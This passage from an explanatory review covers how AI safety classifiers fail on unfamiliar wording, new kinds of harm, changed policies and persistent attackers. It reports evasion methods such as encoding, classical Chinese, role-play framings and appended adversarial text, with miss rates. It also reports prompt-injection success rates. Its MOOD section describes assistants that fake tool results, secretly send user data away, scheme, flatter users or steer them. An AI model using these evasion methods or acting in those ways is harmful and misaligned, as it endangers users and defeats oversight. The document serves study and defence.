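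Most of the misses have little to do with new wording. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplied 73% of the unsafe samples and all of the harmless ones. Its labels come from an automatic toxicity score, and any text above 0.5 counts as unsafe. When the researchers raised that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92%, although its outputs were the same. The score also averages each prompt with its continuation, while the study tested prompts only, so some labels may depend on text that the guard models never received.

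Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 missed far more "implicit" than "explicit" harm, and suggest that it relies on keyword matching. But the profanity results are evidence against this, because Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of swearing, the easiest kind of text to catch with a word list. It probably missed so much because profanity isn't among the hazards it is supposed to flag. The benchmark therefore shows which kinds of text each model covers and how closely the model's classifications match one set of labels. It can't show how the models handle unfamiliar requests, because its samples are all public.

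Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, has the same limitation. It tests newer guard models, such as Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and Granite Guardian 4.1, on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets released in 2023 and 2024. A high score would not show that the newer models have overcome the weakness Young reported.

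### Conversations, classical Chinese and mathematical notation

An unfamiliar format doesn't always make harmful content harder to catch. Kang and colleagues had language models write examples that break rules from more than 150 real policies, along with harmless examples on the same topics. Some were single statements or instructions, and others were conversations. After excluding five very weak guard models, they found that 12 of the remaining 14 had higher F1 scores on conversations about code than on single statements or instructions about it, and 13 of 14 did for cybersecurity. The average improvement was more than five points. The researchers attribute it to the additional context, which is plausible because a conversation can reveal a purpose that a single sentence leaves unclear.

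Adding misleading text had a much larger effect. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five of the strongest models had all flagged and appended text designed to evade detection. WildGuard missed 19.8% of the altered examples, and Granite Guardian 5B missed 92.8%. They had refined the added text using feedback from models, so these results can't be attributed to a change of format alone.

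Some evidence on unfamiliar forms of writing comes from a product in use. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected threats that a guard model made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company, had missed between April and June 2026. Three of them disguised familiar kinds of harm through classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical notation. The table gives four public guard models' F1 scores on these three and on a second classical Chinese set, which the researchers built from a published attack.

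| Guard model | Six general benchmarks, average | Classical Chinese, live | Classical Chinese, published attack | Role-play, live | Mathematical notation, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 93.4 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 77.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 89.0 | 79.4 | 86.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 59.5 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 52.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.2 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 47.9 | 31.5 |

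Qwen3Guard did better on the live classical Chinese than on the general benchmarks, but scored 32 points lower on the other set in the same style. Llama Guard 3 did better on the published attack than on live traffic, so one test set per style is not enough to establish how a model handles it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma scored lower on most of the unfamiliar forms, which Ming and colleagues attribute partly to those models' reliance on English templates.

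F1 scores from different sets aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the set. Judging by the published error rates, about two thirds of the role-play set is harmful, so a model that flagged everything would score about 80. Sangfor's original guard model scored 84 on it while wrongly flagging 67% of the harmless items. Qwen3Guard's 86 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which has an interest in showing that its competitors' models perform poorly.

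Requests in languages with little training data may be even harder for guard models. Sangfor used automated retraining to address 15 new threats, and it failed to fix only one, an attack in such a language. Ming and colleagues explain that the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language.

### The same 100 requests in different words

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) isolated the effect of wording by keeping the requests fixed and changing only how they were phrased. They tested 15 classifiers (13 guard models and a general language model under two different instructions) on 100 plainly unsafe prompts. They wrote an indirect version of each prompt by hand, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning, and used code to make other changes to both the unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The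 table gives the results for two of the guard models, with ranges where they tried several versions of a change.

| Change | Llama Guard 3 8B, harmful missed (%) | Llama Guard 3 8B, harmless flagged (%) | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, harmful missed (%) | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, harmless flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed typing errors | 8 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Disguised keywords | 2–22 | 0–21 | 0–3 | 0–92 |
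| Encoded text | 71–100 | 0–48 | 0–100 | 0–100 |
| Indirect wording | 32 | not tested | 6 | not tested |

Across all 15 classifiers, indirect wording raised the average share of missed prompts from 7% to 30%. The increase ranged from 2 percentage points for one Granite Guardian model to 42 for Llama Guard 2. The indirect requests had the same purpose as the originals, which nearly all the classifiers had handled well, so a new subject or a different safety policy is unlikely to explain the increase. Some of it may arise because indirect requests can be harder to interpret.

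Granite Guardian's low miss rates are less reassuring than they appear. With one kind of disguised keyword, it flagged every harmful prompt but also 92% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly reacting to the odd spelling. On encoded text, it flagged harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate for each of the three codes, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. The indirectly worded prompts included no harmless ones, so we can't tell whether its good result there has a similar cause.

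Bassani and Sanchez also found signs that some models had learned the wording of a published jailbreak. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed 2% of the harmful prompts in at least one of five versions of a known role-play framing. When the researchers reworded the framing but kept its logic, that figure rose to 52%. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it rose from 15% to 68%. The two framings may differ in difficulty, but increases this large are hard to explain unless detection depended heavily on the original wording.

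These static tests show that many public guard models lose recall when familiar harm is described in unfamiliar words, though the size of the loss varies widely. Keyword lists still seem far more brittle. In the *Latent Guard* experiment, substituting synonyms lowered a word list's recall by about 83 points, while indirect wording lowered the average classifier's recall by 23 points in the tests here. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and different kinds of rewording, but the average classifier still caught about 70% of the indirect requests.

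## Can a classifier catch a kind of harm it was never trained on?

Bassani and Sanchez changed only the wording of their harmful requests, so a guard model that missed an indirect version had probably met the same kind of harm in training. A classifier faces a different problem when no training label covers the kind of harm. Suppose all its harmful examples concern violence and weapons, and it has to check a reply that flatters a user into a dangerous decision. No label marks that kind of reply as harmful. The classifier might still flag the reply because it resembles some harmful example, or because the underlying language model learned during pretraining what people tend to object to.

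### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

Developers train public guard models on so much safety data that researchers can rarely be sure a harm is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a labelled training set of 85,164 conversations, built on prompts from a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each reply actually was.

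Most of the seven failures concern what the assistant does, not what the user asks for. Two involve software tools. In "missing tools", the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked. In "hidden tool use", it does something the user never requested, such as sending the user's data to a third party, and doesn't mention it. In "insecure code", it responds to a request for ordinary code with code that has a security flaw. A "scheming" assistant reveals a hidden harmful goal in its written reasoning, a "sycophantic" one puts flattering the user ahead of telling the truth, and a "controlling" one subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour.

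The seventh type, jailbreaks, is the only one in which the user's request is the main problem. Jailbreaks mostly put familiar harms into unfamiliar forms, so the other six types are a better test of whether a classifier can catch a new kind of harm. MOOD is therefore better evidence about classifiers that check a model's replies than about filters on requests.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues checked whether the guard models' training data already contained these types by asking a language model whether sampled conversations had the property that defines each one. The model found the property in between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations. In the training data, it found the property in between 0.3% and 2.9% of conversations for six of the types and in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judging model.

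For each method, they set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless conversations in a test set that resembled the training data. The table gives recall for guard models based on Google's Gemma 2 9B language model. The last two columns of figures show results for two possible remedies. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the published figures.

| Type of harm | Guard model (%) | With two extra detectors (%) | Trained on the other six types too (%) |
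|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8 | 91.1 | not reported |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 2.2 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | 81.6 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3 | 39.2 | 51.8 |

The guard model caught about nine in ten familiar harmful conversations but fewer than one in three unfamiliar ones. It was nearly useless on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception.

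Its best result, 82.7% on controlling replies, is also its least convincing, because that type had the most matches in the training data. Even if most of those matches were errors, they suggest that the data contained a lot of similar text. The results on sycophancy and scheming are better evidence that a guard model can generalise to new kinds of harm, but some of those conversations also contain familiar kinds. In one sycophantic example, the assistant congratulates a user who claims to have killed 13 people, which a guard model could flag without having learned to flag flattery.

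### Does more varied training solve the problem?

Production guard models learn from many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains, and perhaps enough variety teaches a model what harm is in general. To test this, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues held out each of the seven failure types in turn, trained a guard model on the original data and the other six types, and tested it on the held-out type.

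Average recall rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, and recall on scheming more than doubled. But some of the types resemble each other, and adding hidden tool use alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, so variety itself can explain very little of the 30.7% in the table.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of training on varied failures from the effect of training on one that resembles the new type. They trained several guard models, each with only one extra type of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any model that had not trained on its type flagged it. Average recall was 47.0%, only about five points below that of the models trained on six types together. This comparison probably understates the value of variety, because the single-type models were allowed more false alarms. Each had its own 1% false positive rate, so the six relevant models together could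 have flagged up to 6% of familiar harmless conversations.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some kinds of harm but isn't dependable, and the individual results support this. Recall on hidden tool use reached 40.7% for this Gemma model but 0.5% for the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Both models still missed almost all the insecure code.

### Asking whether a text is familiar

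A guard model estimates whether a text is harmful. An out-of-distribution detector scores how different a text is from the training data, so it can flag an unusual conversation even if no one has labelled that kind of conversation as harmful. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues proposed using both.

One of their detectors measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the usual definition is

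$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the safe training conversations, so that conversations unlike them would tend to have higher perplexity. If the model gives every token in a conversation a probability of one quarter, the conversation's perplexity is 4.

The other detector uses the guard model's activations. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of activations at the last token of a conversation, $\mu$ the average of these vectors over the safe training conversations, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

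$$D(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

This measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation that differs from the average by 5 on the first activation has a distance of 5, while one that differs by 5 on the second has a distance of only 0.5, because differences of that size are common there.

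The researchers added the detector's score to the guard model's:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations. This kept the test fair because the tuning did not use the seven held-out types.

The paper's headline result is a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%. However, the published averages include the familiar harmful conversations, on which the combined methods and the plain guard model all score about 91%. Without them, the average for the guard model with both detectors is 39.2%, up from 31.3%. The improvement is about as large as the headline figures imply, but it starts from a lower base. (*MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, the project's public table of results, includes the familiar set in its averages too, though its description says otherwise. It also gives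 the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector a recall of 17.4% on missing tools, where the paper gives 2.7%.)

Most of the gain came from jailbreaks and scheming. Perplexity works best when many words in a conversation are unusual, as in a reply full of flattery. It didn't help with tool deception, because a single false claim about a tool barely changes the average over a long conversation. The Mahalanobis detector alone improved results somewhat on tools and code, but the paper's figures for those types all stayed below 10%.

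Even these small gains are hard to interpret. MOOD's training data includes successful tool calls labelled safe, but its test sets contain no harmless tool use or secure code for comparison. A detector might therefore score better on harmful tool use and insecure code by reacting to their format rather than to anything the assistant did wrong.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues also report that adding detectors helped more than using a guard model 20 times larger. This claim is based on the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model alone. Both averages include familiar harm. The difference is tiny, and the result did not hold for Gemma, where the smallest model with both detectors reached 34.8%, while the two larger guard models alone reached 38.8% and 40.4%. The Mahalanobis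 detector is still attractive because it needs little extra computation, since it reuses activations that the guard model already computes.

### The cost in harmless but unusual text

A detector that flags unfamiliar text will flag plenty of harmless text. To measure this, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through the same systems with the same thresholds.

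| System | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0 |
| With perplexity | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 |
| With both | 97.8 |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6 |

Suppose a service receives a million harmless conversations, and 1% of them are in a language new to the Mahalanobis detector. The detector would flag about 9,800 of those and about 9,900 of the rest, so this small group of users would roughly double the number of false alarms. If flagged conversations are blocked, this would also be a serious problem for those users, because the service would block nearly everything they wrote.

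Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's fitting data reduced its false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left its average recall on harm unchanged. The researchers take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the flagged text is harmless. That seems right for a language, because text in a given language is easy to identify and collect. Removing false alarms would be harder for the many small kinds of unusual text that ordinary users produce, and 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%.

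MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the guard model may have got its perfect result on Swahili by passing everything in that language.

### Finance, medicine and law

Specialised subjects fall somewhere between new wording and new harm. A guard model may have learned about fraud in general and still fail to recognise it in technical language. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one misleads people about how risky the asset is. A reader who doesn't know the term has little reason to suspect anything.

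The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. They trained a guard model, ExpGuard, on 19,907 examples from these fields and 36,746 general ones. The table gives F1 scores on 2,275 test items, including those for a version of ExpGuard trained without the specialised examples.

| Guard model | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All responses |
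|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard, no specialised data | not reported | not reported | not reported | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| ExpGuard 7B | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The version of ExpGuard trained without specialised data is the most useful for judging generalisation, because it differs from the full model only in its training data. It scored 85.3 on prompts, about the same as WildGuard, so a good general guard model already handles much of this material. Adding the specialised examples raised the score by 8 points without reducing ExpGuard's scores on public benchmarks.

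The same specialised examples added less than one point on responses. Choi and colleagues emphasise that ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 15.3 points on responses, but the version without specialised training beat WildGuard by 14.6. Nearly all of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the larger and more varied general data. Knowing the jargon may have mattered so little because a response often states explicitly what a technical request only implies.

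ExpGuard's score of 93.3 shows that once developers know a gap exists, they can close it by collecting examples of the harm the classifier misses. It does not show that ExpGuard can catch unfamiliar harm, because the same procedure produced its training and test items.

Some of the test's labels are also debatable. One prompt that the researchers count as harmful asks how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which they admit "isn't always illegal". Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote. Several of the researchers, who had worked in banking, then checked the finance labels and agreed with nearly all of them, but no doctor or lawyer checked the other two fields. Differences in policy may therefore explain part of ShieldGemma's very low score.

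Llama Guard 3 and two other guard models flagged a larger share of the harmful specialised prompts after certain jailbreak methods had disguised them. Choi and colleagues suspect that the models missed the harm in the original prompts and flagged the disguised ones because of their odd form. If so, some of such models' recall on jailbreak benchmarks doesn't come from recognising harm.

Kang and colleagues found that guard models' performance varied between fields but was fairly consistent within each. An operator who tests a guard model on a few topics in a field may therefore learn something about how it handles the rest of that field.

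### When the rules change

A kind of harm can also be new to a classifier because someone has changed the definition of harm. A bank might forbid its chatbot from discussing particular investments, which no general safety dataset would label harmful. The classifier may have trained on similar text, but the correct label is now different.

Most guard models learn one policy and apply it to everything. In a comparison of monitors, *OwlSight* (2026) had to use Qwen3Guard's fixed categories because the tested configuration did not accept other policies. Models that accept a written policy can still learn to ignore it. If every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text does not help predict the label, so training does not push the model to use it.

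*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on each of five policies in turn and tested it on all five. A model trained on the policy at one extreme classified everything as safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy examples, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Training on many policies is one remedy, but how the policies are paired with examples matters. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), also about images, adds 1,908 matched groups to its training data. Each group pairs one image with two policies, one that forbids the image and one that permits it. A model that ignores the policy must give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half of these examples right and can improve only by using the policy. The training data also includes reworded versions of the policies,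 which should make it harder for a model to memorise an answer for each policy.

However, adding policies doesn't necessarily help a classifier generalise more broadly. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small text classifier whose score on a policy benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26 after its developers added policies from that benchmark's training set. The gains on two other benchmarks were minor. Similarly, with ExpGuard, new examples mostly helped on similar material.

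### Do classifiers that read a policy generalise better?

Some newer classifiers take a written policy as input along with each text, and many of them write out their reasoning before classifying the text. In principle, an operator who discovers a new kind of harm can describe it in a paragraph and start blocking it the same day, without retraining the classifier. This would combine a keyword list's ease of editing with a learned model's ability to use context.

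OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The smaller model was right on 43.6% of texts, compared with 32.1% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. The test is strict, since a model that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time. The results show that the additional training helped, but OpenAI does not say how the test policies relate to the training ones, so it is unclear how the models handle policies unlike those in training.

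Evidence from outside OpenAI is less favorable to gpt-oss-safeguard. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a competing model, reports an overall F1 score of 90.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 90.3 for a Gemma model with no training as a guard. If that result is typical, the ability to follow a written policy comes mostly from the general language model. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found a small advantage for guard models that reason in words, which outperformed otherwise similar models by 3% to 4% on tests with custom policies.

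A more direct test is to change the policy and leave the text alone. *LPG* (2026) takes harmful examples from a benchmark and deletes only the rule that each one violates, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3 4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard 8B did so in only 36%, although *DynaGuard* (2025) describes it as built specifically for user-written rules, using a dataset of 40,000 policies. When *LPG* deleted the whole policy, all three models judged almost every text safe. DynaGuard therefore needed some policy to flag a text, but it often still flagged the text after the relevant rule was deleted.

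LPG is also a guard model, so its developers had a reason to look for faults in DynaGuard. But their own model did little better when other researchers tested it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) took 182 cases that LPG had flagged and removed the violated rule from each. LPG changed its verdict in 44.5% of them. When the researchers instead replaced the rule with one that permitted the same behaviour, LPG changed its verdict in 7.1%, or about 13 cases. In related tests, LPG named the correct rule 91% to 95% of the time, so it could usually identify the rule that applied, but the rule's content had little effect on the verdict.

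This looks very much like shortcut learning. In most training data, a text that matches the topic of a prohibition also violates it, so a model can do well by checking whether the topics match. If an operator relaxed a rule, such a model would still flag text that the rule now allows.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) provides some evidence that classifiers can generalize to unfamiliar subject areas. It tests a four-billion-parameter model that judges whether an AI agent's actions on the web comply with a policy. The researchers trained the model on four of five subject areas at a time and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy fell from about 93% on familiar areas to an average of 90.8% on unfamiliar ones, a much smaller drop than for MOOD's guard models. The researchers argue, fairly, that a model relying on quirks of particular areas would have done worse. But this test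 wouldn't detect a shortcut that works in all five areas, and they would need to alter the rules themselves to find one.

Independent tests don't show that guard models trained to read policies generalise better than good general-purpose models given the same instructions. Both can at least try to apply a rule that no training label covered, which a guard model with fixed categories cannot do.

Training on labelled examples may still be the better choice when an operator has plenty of them, but they don't yet exist for a new kind of harm. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. *BARRED* (2026) likewise claims that models that read policies are less accurate than ones fine-tuned for a single task, although it promotes a method for that kind of fine-tuning.

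Models that reason about every text are also slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that for subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a reasoning model to review. The classifiers are meant to have high recall and only have to recognise the subject, which is easier than judging harm. But the reasoning model never reviews a text that they fail to select, so its ability to apply a new rule doesn't help if the new harm falls outside the subjects they were trained to recognise.

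## What changes when an attacker keeps trying?

Most of the tests described so far gave a classifier a fixed set of prompts and counted its errors. Someone who wants a harmful answer instead rewords the same request until one version gets past the filter.

### Averages and worst cases

Let $m(x)$ be 1 if a filter misses the harmful text $x$ and 0 if it catches it. A static test draws texts from some distribution $D$ and estimates an average:

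$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[m(x)]$$

An attacker with one purpose has a whole set $V$ of texts that would serve it, and can succeed whenever

$$\max_{x\in V} m(x) = 1$$

In other words, it is enough that the filter misses one text in the set. An adaptive attack is a search for that text.

The generalisation gap is the difference between two averages, so a filter with a small gap may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a filter catches 99.0% of familiar harmful requests and 98.9% of unfamiliar ones, at the same false positive rate. The gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but if there are 10,000 unfamiliar ways to word one request and the filter's errors are spread evenly, about 110 of them will pass. Conversely, a filter with only 90% recall might make all its errors on fraud requests, which wouldn't help someone who wants to build a weapon.

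*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a lower bound on the loss attackers cause. If a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and each success does at least $\lambda$ of damage, then the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however low the filter's average error is. For example, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. A static test on ordinary traffic does not estimate $\alpha$, $\sigma$ or $\lambda$.

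The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers reported success rates near zero for most of them.

### A hundred attempts at 1% each

The 63% figure given near the start, for 100 attempts with a 1% chance each, assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. All 100 then fail with a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

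$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

An attacker has an even chance of getting past the 99% filter within 69 attempts, and past the 99.9% filter within 693. Cutting the filter's miss rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That makes a big difference to someone who types each attempt by hand, but much less to someone running a program that submits thousands for a few dollars.

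The same arithmetic can make an attack look more successful than it was. If an automated judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one apparent success about 63% of the time. Researchers who allow many attempts per request therefore need to check apparent successes by hand.

### Unequal requests and correlated attempts

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) examined data from repeated attempts to jailbreak several chat models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this probability over all the prompts usually fell much more slowly, because the easy prompts succeed early and most of the remaining failures come from a few prompts that rarely succeed.

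All the rows below have an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt, so a test with one attempt per request could not distinguish between them.

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Spread smoothly around an average of 1% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 2% for half of the requests, zero for the rest | 43.4% | 50.0% |
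| 10% for a tenth of the requests, zero for the rest | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Certain for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The second row uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the share of attackers above.) For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is approximately

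$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 99$, the exact share is $99/(99+N)$, which gives the figures in the table.

The researchers fitted this model to 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. They did this for three types of attack on two chat models, with two automated judges. The predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, was wrong by 12.04 points and generally underestimated the risk. It treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed.

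Feng, Liu and colleagues also found that one type of attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts. A developer who tests each attack once could therefore prepare for the wrong one. The attacks targeted chat models rather than separate classifiers, but the same statistical reasoning applies to both.

Attempts on a single request can also be correlated. A filter that catches one version will probably catch near-copies of it, so trying 100 near-copies may be little more likely to succeed than trying one. In published figures for prompt injection against Anthropic's models, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures from a system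 card for Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two later models. The last column is calculated from the first-attempt rate.

| Model | Success on first attempt (%) | Attempts allowed | Measured success (%) | Success if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |
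| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | over 99.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 achieved about as much as 21 independent attempts would have, and the 200 on Opus 4.6 about as much as eight. Differences between the test scenarios would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the shortfall comes from correlation between attempts. The two models also had different tests, which may account for most of the difference between them. With safeguards switched on, the 200-attempt success rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

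An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed the figure for independent attempts, because each attempt can be more likely to succeed than the last.

### Rate limits and account bans

The formula leaves out the time and money each attempt takes, and an operator can increase either. A limit of ten attempts a day spreads 100 attempts over ten days but leaves the 63% unchanged.

A ban instead forces the attacker to keep getting new accounts. Suppose an operator closes any account after five blocked prompts, and the filter stops 99% of independent attempts. Each account then gives the attacker a 4.9% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. This is a nuisance if an account requires only an email address, but it could be a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity or a new payment card. In three of the combinations that Feng, Liu and colleagues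 tested, succeeding on 95% of the requests took between 223 and 484 attempts per request. Under this rule, an attacker would have to be ready to lose about 45 to 97 accounts on a single request.

Bans also affect harmless users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts over a year can expect ten wrongful blocks, and a permanent limit of five would ban about 97% of such users. Counting only the blocks within a single day would spare nearly all of them if their false alarms were independent, but false alarms are correlated too. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or an engineer who tests security software, might get five wrongful blocks in one morning.

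Operators can limit only the attempts they see. Anyone can download a public guard model such as Llama Guard and search for its errors privately, as often as they like. An attacker can also find inputs that get past one filter and then try them on another.

### Thirteen moderators in EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Alibaba researchers, measured how much an adaptive attacker gains over a static test. The study started with 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The texts cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that directs people off the platform. Each moderator first judged the original texts. An automated attacker then had twelve rounds to find versions that the moderator would pass.

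Ten of the thirteen moderators were prompted judges, of which seven were large commercial or open models and three were small open models. The other three were copies of the small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled examples from a moderation platform.

An attacker could get any text past a filter by removing the harmful content, so the researchers count only "readable" successes. A rewritten text counts if the moderator passes it and a separate model scores it at least 0.5 for still conveying the original harmful meaning.

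| Moderator | Original texts missed (%) | Readable success after twelve rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | not reported | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | not reported | 90.6 |
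| Qwen3-8B | not reported | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | not reported | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | not reported | 92.5 |

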